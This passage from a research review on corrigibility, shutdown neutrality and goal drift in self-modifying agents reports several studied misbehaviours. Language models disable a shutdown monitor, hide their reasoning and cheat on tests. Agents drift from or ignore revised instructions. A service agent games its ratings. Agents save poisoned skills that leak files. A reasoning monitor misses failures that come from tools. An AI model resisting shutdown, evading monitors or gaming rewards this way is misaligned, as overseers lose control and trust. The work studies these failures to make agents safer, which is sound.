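The models lost at most 1 per cent in usefulness. The training also carried over to choices with uncertain results, which is encouraging because the models had trained only on choices with guaranteed ones. But on the main test they gave something up to influence their shutdown in about two-thirds or more of cases, which a neutral agent would never do.

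The reward might have made the models more random, which would also lower rates that started near 100 per cent. To test this, the researchers offered the models choices in which influencing the shutdown time improved the work. The trained models still took that option at least 94.6 per cent of the time when it meant a later shutdown. Randomness alone can't explain why Qwen3-14B fell below 50 per cent when the gain was small.

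### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before its normal shutdown, or press the delay button and reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent always delays and collects 4. A perfectly neutral agent delays half the time and collects 3 on average, yet both get the maximum usefulness score. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thorstad argues that a longer run is often better because the agent can keep doing good work, and that a neutral agent can't take this into account.

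Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in a world where they rarely choose their shutdown time outright. The loss in the legal example is small, but nobody has yet measured the loss in realistic work.

Hudson also objects to how these agents treat unlikely events. In one version of the theory, the agent adds up its expected scores for the possible shutdown times without weighting them by likelihood. Suppose a shutdown on Monday is 99 per cent likely and one on Friday is 1 per cent likely. Plan A scores 5 in both cases, while plan B scores 4 on Monday and 7 on Friday. If the agent gives the two days equal weight, it prefers B, by 11 to 10, although A is better on average, by 5 to 4.03. After a shutdown command, such an agent might go on planning for the tiny chance that the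 command fails. It could use fixed weights that favour Monday, but it couldn't adjust them when the odds changed.

Thorstad also doubts that designers need to give up so much. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has made a request. A request to shut down can change what the agent wants, because it is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind ignoring it. Thorstad disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when they were about to cause a catastrophe, which he thinks would take much more than imperfect alignment.

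This is a good reply if the agent believes what people tell it and cares about what they want, but designers need corrigibility most when they have got that part of the goal wrong. A lack of preference about shutdown is meant to work regardless of the rest of the goal. Thornley expects it to be easier to teach than good values because it is simple and trainers can easily observe when an agent shuts down. However, none of the experiments involved an agent that could rewrite its own preferences or build a successor, so they don't show whether neutrality would survive self-modification.

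### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single goal with five separate scores, called utility heads. In order of importance, they reward waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the others.

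For example, suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the mildest irreversible side effect lowers the agent's score by 0.1 before weighting. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. If the agent acts without permission, its score for waiting falls from 1 to −1, which lowers its weighted total by 68 points, whereas the task can change that total by at most 2. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) favours an even stricter ranking, in which no amount of a lower value can outweigh a higher one.

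Nayebi proves that in a single step the best policy always proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it, so somebody has to judge every action. He also proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that an overseer stops the agent whenever its action would be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average.

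The medical agent shows how much depends on the overseer. It proposes the short treatment and waits, and doctors who don't know about the disability approve it. The truth score penalises false statements but not silence, so the agent needn't mention the disability. The score for side effects would help only if the designers had thought to include disability in it.

The guarantee allows for small errors in the scores and in the agent's planning. In one step, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 11, so with a total error of 0.01 the chance could be as high as 11 per cent. Spreading the weights further apart lowers the constant, but a larger weight magnifies any mistake in the score it multiplies.

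For longer tasks, the guarantee is much weaker than it looks. Nayebi requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its highest score. The smallest margin can't exceed the weight on side effects, and M is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must heavily discount everything after the present step. Even then, errors compound, and with γ = 0.1 the bound on the chance of failure is 11,111 times as large for five steps as for one. Tětek and colleagues similarly found that a slightly careless agent could lose everything later.

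Nayebi ensures that successors are corrigible by requiring every new agent to inherit the same five scores. An attacker could overwrite these scores, and he proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The paper's results are proofs, and it doesn't measure how much the waiting and caution would reduce performance.

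### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson keeps the original goal but changes what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose an agent gets 10 for reaching a target and has to cross a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. It can first take a detour, which reduces its reward by 1, to press a button that disables the tile. Hudson also lets the agent refuse any request without penalty. Whether it accepts or refuses, its reward is the expected value of refusing under the original goal, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The table uses a bonus of 0.1.

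| Choice | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the tile and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and shuts down if the tile signals a shutdown request. Accepting the request yields slightly more reward than refusing it, and refusing would yield more than making the detour, so the agent has no reason to refuse or make the detour. It also doesn't try to attract requests, since it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one comes.

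The transformed agent cares only about its immediate reward. It still pursues long-term projects, because the reward for each action includes a prediction of everything that would follow. But it gets that reward when it selects the action, before carrying it out. Any change it then makes to its goal comes too late to affect the reward, so it has no motive to tamper with its goal.

This also seems to solve the coin problem. The indifferent agent built an arm because it considered only the cases in which nobody pressed the button. Hudson's agent considers what would happen if it refused to shut down, and the arm wouldn't make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues had suggested that this kind of reasoning might help.

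Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no value on the agent having a particular goal. Until somebody requests a change, the agent does as well as the original would have done if it could refuse, assuming that its actions have the same effects whichever goal it holds. But it still plans as if it would refuse, so, like an indifferent agent, it ignores the chance of a shutdown and would start the two-day treatment on the evening when the doctors were likely to turn it off.

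The basic method doesn't make an agent's successors corrigible. Hudson therefore adds a penalty, large enough to outweigh any benefit, for creating incorrigible agents, and lets the agent refuse changes to its successors as well as to itself. To apply the penalty, designers have to know which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves a general definition of these actions to later work and suggests that, for now, designers could count any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

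In two tests on small grids, agents trained this way usually accepted corrections and otherwise carried on with their task. Hudson then gave three language models programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17 to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated on 92 per cent of the problems, about as often as before. The experiment shows that language models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but it did not test whether training would make them hold it.

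The method relies on accurate predictions of what would happen after a refusal, but a trained agent rarely refuses. Hudson suggests that, during training, a decision to accept should take effect only with some probability, which decreases over time. When the decision does not take effect, the agent can learn what follows a refusal. An agent may also disable the button if doing so carries no penalty, or damage it by accident while doing something else.

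Accepting corrections also doesn't ensure that the corrections are good. The doctors can fix the agent's mistake about disability only if they notice it, and the agent will accept a bad correction through the same channel just as readily. Hudson warns that people could use the channel to turn an agent with a beneficial goal to private ends, and wants rules about who may use it and which changes they may make. An agent designed to resist such changes would have to judge for itself which corrections were legitimate, and it might base that judgement on the goal the doctors were trying to correct.

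## Goal drift in systems that change themselves today

Many working AI systems can now change parts of themselves between tasks. Most change only what surrounds their language model, such as its prompts, its memories of earlier tasks, the tools it can call and the code that organises its work. A few also retrain the model's weights. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that, in practice, Hyperagents mainly revise their written instructions, while the Darwin Gödel Machine writes code.

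### How close they come to the theory's agent

Pu and colleagues illustrate the depths of self-change with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could add an instruction to test every patch, which changes how it works. It could change the rule that selects examples for its next round of training, which changes how it learns. It could also change the procedure that produces such rules, for instance by comparing several candidate rules instead of adjusting one. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases where a system revises that last procedure and uses the new version in later rounds. In their example, the task objective and the tests for accepting a change stay fixed.

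Few systems meet this definition, and those that do have short histories. The coding agent SICA made 15 successive edits to itself, and its score on 50 software tasks rose from 17 per cent to a peak of 53 per cent. The system MASS retrained its weights and rewrote its workflows for two cycles, using the updated model to judge its own progress.

In Omohundro's argument, an agent rejects a harmful change because it predicts the result and judges it by its present goal. Most present systems instead keep or discard changes based on a benchmark score, a user's rating or another model's evaluation. The language model may propose the change itself, but usually to improve at the kind of task it has just attempted, without predicting the change's other effects. As with Omohundro's agent, one change can affect every later decision, but most of these systems don't judge the predicted result by their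 present goal, so his argument gives little reason to expect their goals to last.

### Agents that wander from their instructions

Goal drift is the gradual movement of an agent's effective goal away from the one its designers gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The model's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, set its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals conflicted in the simulation. Over 30 quarters, the model received news of more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, which favoured the other goal but never included an order to adopt it.

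The drift score is the fall in the share of available money that goes into the right companies, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. When the prompt only stated the goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the model's only goal and that the model should ignore the other one.

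Another of their experiments tested whether a model would keep pursuing an instrumental goal after it had served its purpose. They told the model to make money until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to its real goal of cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. The models were generally worse at selling the wrong shares they already held than at buying the right ones.

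The models could have drifted because the original instruction was now far back in the text. To test this, the researchers replaced the money-making phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the phase but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. This time drift grew with the number of strings, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. If they were copying it, an agent can change itself without editing anything, because each action adds to a record that serves as its memory.

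In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with models from 2025. These models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters under the original pressure. The researchers then had them take over partway through a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal. In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini spent a long first phase cutting emissions and was then supposed to return to its real goal of making profits. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

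Most of the models that failed to recover in that version had identified the right goal. They put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones, although their instructions were to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. So the wording of the goal, and apparently its meaning, stayed the same, but the models applied it to only part of what they did.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually did too. A model that ignores the new prompt would have appeared stable in a test that never changed the goal. A low drift score is therefore ambiguous, because the persistence that helps an agent resist pressure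 may also make it slow to accept a correction.

Apparent drift may also occur because an agent holds another value more strongly than the goal it was given. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a written rule and 12 tasks, and put comments in the code that argued against the rule. In one case, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier security check, and the comments argued for checking again. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule every time. When the researchers reversed the rule and the comments, so that the comments favoured speed, it showed no such drift.

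GPT-5 mini may therefore have moved away from its instruction and towards something that training had taught it to value more. Grok Code Fast 1 didn't fit this pattern, since it gave up a rule that protected users' privacy in response to comments that anonymous data was less useful. The study also covered only three pairs of values, all related to safety.

Agents fail in other ways on much longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered, and these meltdowns were not clearly connected to the model running out of room for its records. According to the survey, an agent can also drift when it compresses those records to save space. This is the danger of coarse-graining in practice, because the agent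 has to decide what to discard before it knows what it will need.

### Useful changes that weaken safety

In the investment fund, only the transcript accumulated. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that deliberately change themselves to perform better, and uses the term "misevolution" for cases where such changes lead to unintended harm.

One coding agent wrote down strategies it had learned from three rounds of fixing software bugs. Another system spent 20 rounds improving its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to produce an answer. The researchers then gave both systems harmful coding requests. The two systems used different language models, so their rows in the table aren't comparable. The table shows percentages before the change, after it, and after an attempted repair.

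| What changed | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4 → 54.4 → 66.9 | 0.6 → 20.6 → 13.1 |
| Workflow | 36.3 → 5.6 → 13.1 | 54.4 → 83.1 → 77.5 |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them, favouring the more detailed ones. That helps with ordinary programming, but a more detailed answer to a harmful request is often more dangerous. To repair the workflow, the researchers added an instruction to the combining step to pay attention to safety. For the other agent, they added a note that its memories were for reference only. Both repairs helped, but neither restored the original behaviour.

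Safety can also collapse suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds, and its behaviour was stable for the first 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. Its instructions hadn't changed, but in practice it now treated "good service" as whatever customers rated highly. This is close to a goal keeping its wording but changing its meaning, although the agent may just have learned a bad way of achieving the old goal.

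Some failures in the study don't involve the agents' goals and could result from carelessness alone. In 25 test cases, agents built a tool for one task and reused it in a second task where security mattered. On average across eight language models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used it without the necessary checks.

Changes to weights may have deeper effects. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on problems they set themselves, and all had become less safe. In the runs the researchers tracked over time, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Ordinary fine-tuning causes similar forgetting, but here the model generates its own training data, so developers have less control over what it learns. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per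 cent.

An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so comparing it before and after a change leaves some doubt about the cause. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each self-changing agent with one that couldn't change, using 48 task sequences written for a personal assistant. The self-changing agent first handled ordinary requests and could revise its instructions, memory handling or tools. The researchers then stopped further changes and gave both agents new tasks. No attacker took part. In one sequence, the self-changing agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked, though it should have removed them by default.

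Self-change raised the completion rate on the later tasks from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. The researchers also selected 720 safety tests that the unchanging agents passed, and the self-changing agents failed 316 of them. Because of that selection, this result overstates the difference between the two. Across all the candidate tests, the self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32 per cent) and the unchanging agents failed 833 (24 per cent). Even this gap may be larger than in ordinary use, because the researchers revised the candidates to find cases where the two agents behaved differently.

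Das and colleagues also tried to catch the failures by monitoring an agent's written reasoning. Their monitor flagged 56 of 79 harmful outputs and 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the failures that came from revised instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those that came from tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when it calls a faulty tool, because the fault is in the tool's code.

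Attackers can exploit the same process. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to send private configuration files to an outside address and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, somebody makes a routine request, and the agent follows the saved procedure and leaks the files. The researchers alternated malicious and harmless tasks, erased everything except the agent's library of saved skills, and then gave the agent new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method they tested saved unsafe skills, and 15 then caused harm in the new tasks.

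A filter that could delete or narrow parts of a skill, but never add to it, reduced harm in the new tasks from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. It also removed some steps that later work needed. A gentler version cut harm by 16 percentage points and kept the agent's usefulness in the new tasks within 1.3 points of its unfiltered level. Choosing better experience can also make agents less useful. According to *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents that stored examples of their own refusals became safer but completed fewer legitimate tasks.

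Much of the damage from memory seems reversible. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe behaviour fell substantially when the researchers removed the memory shaped by an agent's past. Shao and colleagues tested models on a related set of 40 cases, and without stored experience the models behaved safely in all 40. However, deleting the memory also deletes the useful things the agent has learned, and someone has to notice the problem first.

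*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark can record every update and still miss goal drift if the standard for choosing updates has also changed. Pu and colleagues mention a system in which the evaluator developed alongside the skills it judged. Without fixed reference points, one of its measures came to pass almost every report.

### Tracking drift as a system improves

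Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure improvement and drift together. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 189 tasks and up to 20 cycles to improve its work on each. Their drift index combines changes in an answer's meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical properties, with the most weight on meaning. They used a small trial to set a danger level of 0.44, and also counted rule violations, such as making up facts.

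| Tasks | Quality (start → end) | Relative gain | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 → 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Maths | 0.689 → 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 → 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

The first gains came with little drift. By the second or third cycle, the ratio that Sahoo and colleagues use to compare quality with drift had fallen from nearly 1 to between 0.6 and 0.7, where it stayed. They suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, which would capture most of the improvement.

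This is probably weak evidence about goals. The index measures how far answers have moved, and improving an answer often changes it. If the model corrects its solution to a maths problem from 14 to 18, the meaning of its answer has changed, but its goal of solving the problem has not. An agent could also adopt a new goal and keep giving its old answers for as long as they served that goal.

The model doesn't seem to change either. Sahoo and colleagues call the work recursive self-improvement, but in the main experiments Qwen3-8B appears only to revise its answers repeatedly, with no change to its weights, memory or tools. That wouldn't meet Pu and colleagues' definition, and revising the answer to one problem needn't affect how the model tackles the next.

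The reported figures also conflict. Sahoo and colleagues write in one place that 27.5 per cent of the tasks settled within the limit, but give the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5 per cent. They give the higher percentage elsewhere, but a caption repeats that most tasks did not settle. They also report 3,780 cycles in total, which would require all 189 tasks to run for the full 20 cycles. Yet their rules end a task once it settles, which took about eight cycles on average. The pattern of early gains with little sacrifice may well be real, but the exact numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

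### Whether reflection unsettles a model's priorities

A model might also change its priorities by thinking about them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen et al., 2024) raises the concern that a model capable of long tasks, which must often consider whether to try something else, might also reconsider the priorities that keep it safe. It might then drop them if they aren't reflectively stable.

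One study compared GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4. In one experiment, the models saw worked maths solutions cut off at various points and were asked whether to change approach. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to recommend a change just before the point where the solution switched methods, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. A second experiment, on learning which of three options gave the highest reward, found no clear difference that grew with the models' general ability.

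The third experiment tested whether the models' preferences were consistent. The researchers used Dominion, a card game in which players choose cards to add to their decks. They showed the models pairs drawn from sets of six cards and asked which card they preferred. Some of the answers formed loops, like the preferences of Omohundro's traveller. GPT-4 had far fewer loops than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a loop and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to, however they worded the question.

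Lucassen and colleagues offer two interpretations. More advanced models may be approaching a consistent set of preferences that still lets people correct them, or they may be losing the inconsistencies that make correction possible. The experiment can't show which is right. It also tested preferences about cards, which are only a means of winning the game. A sensible player would remove a loop in those preferences without changing what they ultimately wanted.

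The researchers call their results "very preliminary", and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models. The closest recent evidence, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), is indirect. It tests whether models' moral verdicts are stable and decisive, whether they respond sensibly as the stakes rise, and whether they give way when everyone affected would want them to. No frontier model tested met all four conditions in all three scenarios, and the same model could score near the top in one scenario and near the bottom in another. Newer models' priorities therefore still seem to depend heavily on the situation, but this doesn't show what would happen if a model examined its own priorities.

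### What the measurements say about terminal goals

Almost all of these experiments supply the goal in a prompt. A model may pursue profits for an imaginary fund only because training has made it follow instructions. In that case profit is a subgoal, and Bostrom's argument does not imply that subgoals last. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals from prompts, not goals acquired in training. They also cite evidence that language models sometimes act to keep training from changing their values without being instructed to.

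A change in behaviour usually has several possible explanations. When GPT-5 mini began repeating its security checks against orders, it might have had a stable goal of maintaining security. It might instead have had the goal of pleasing whoever seemed to be in charge, and misread the comments as new orders. Or it might have had no lasting goal and just matched the tone of the surrounding text. The reversed experiment counts against the last two explanations, because under either one, comments favouring speed should also have changed the model's behaviour. Such comparisons reveal more about a model's underlying goals than a single drift score does, but they can't show that security is a goal in itself for the model.

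Whether a goal has changed also depends on which part of the system was modified. If an agent becomes safe again once its memory is removed, any goals in its weights have probably survived. Retraining the weights could destroy a terminal goal, but the studies of such retraining measured only refusals and safe answers. A model might stop refusing because it has lost the goal of avoiding harm or the ability to recognise harmful requests.

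Behavioural tests also describe a system only as it is when tested. Wang and colleagues argue that people need to know what kind of learner a self-changing system will become. They suggest giving the system the same set of corrections at different stages and checking whether its behaviour still shifts as much. Menon and colleagues' experiment with rewriting the system prompt comes close to this, but the agents in it had changed only their own transcripts. Pu and colleagues consider it an open question whether alignment would survive if a system kept revising its own improvement procedure.

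The theory's central case is an agent that foresees how a change would alter what it wants and decides whether to accept it, as Gandhi does with the pill. Lucassen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked GPT-4 whether it wanted to change its preferences. But GPT-4 was choosing between playing cards, and its answer did not affect what it would want afterwards.
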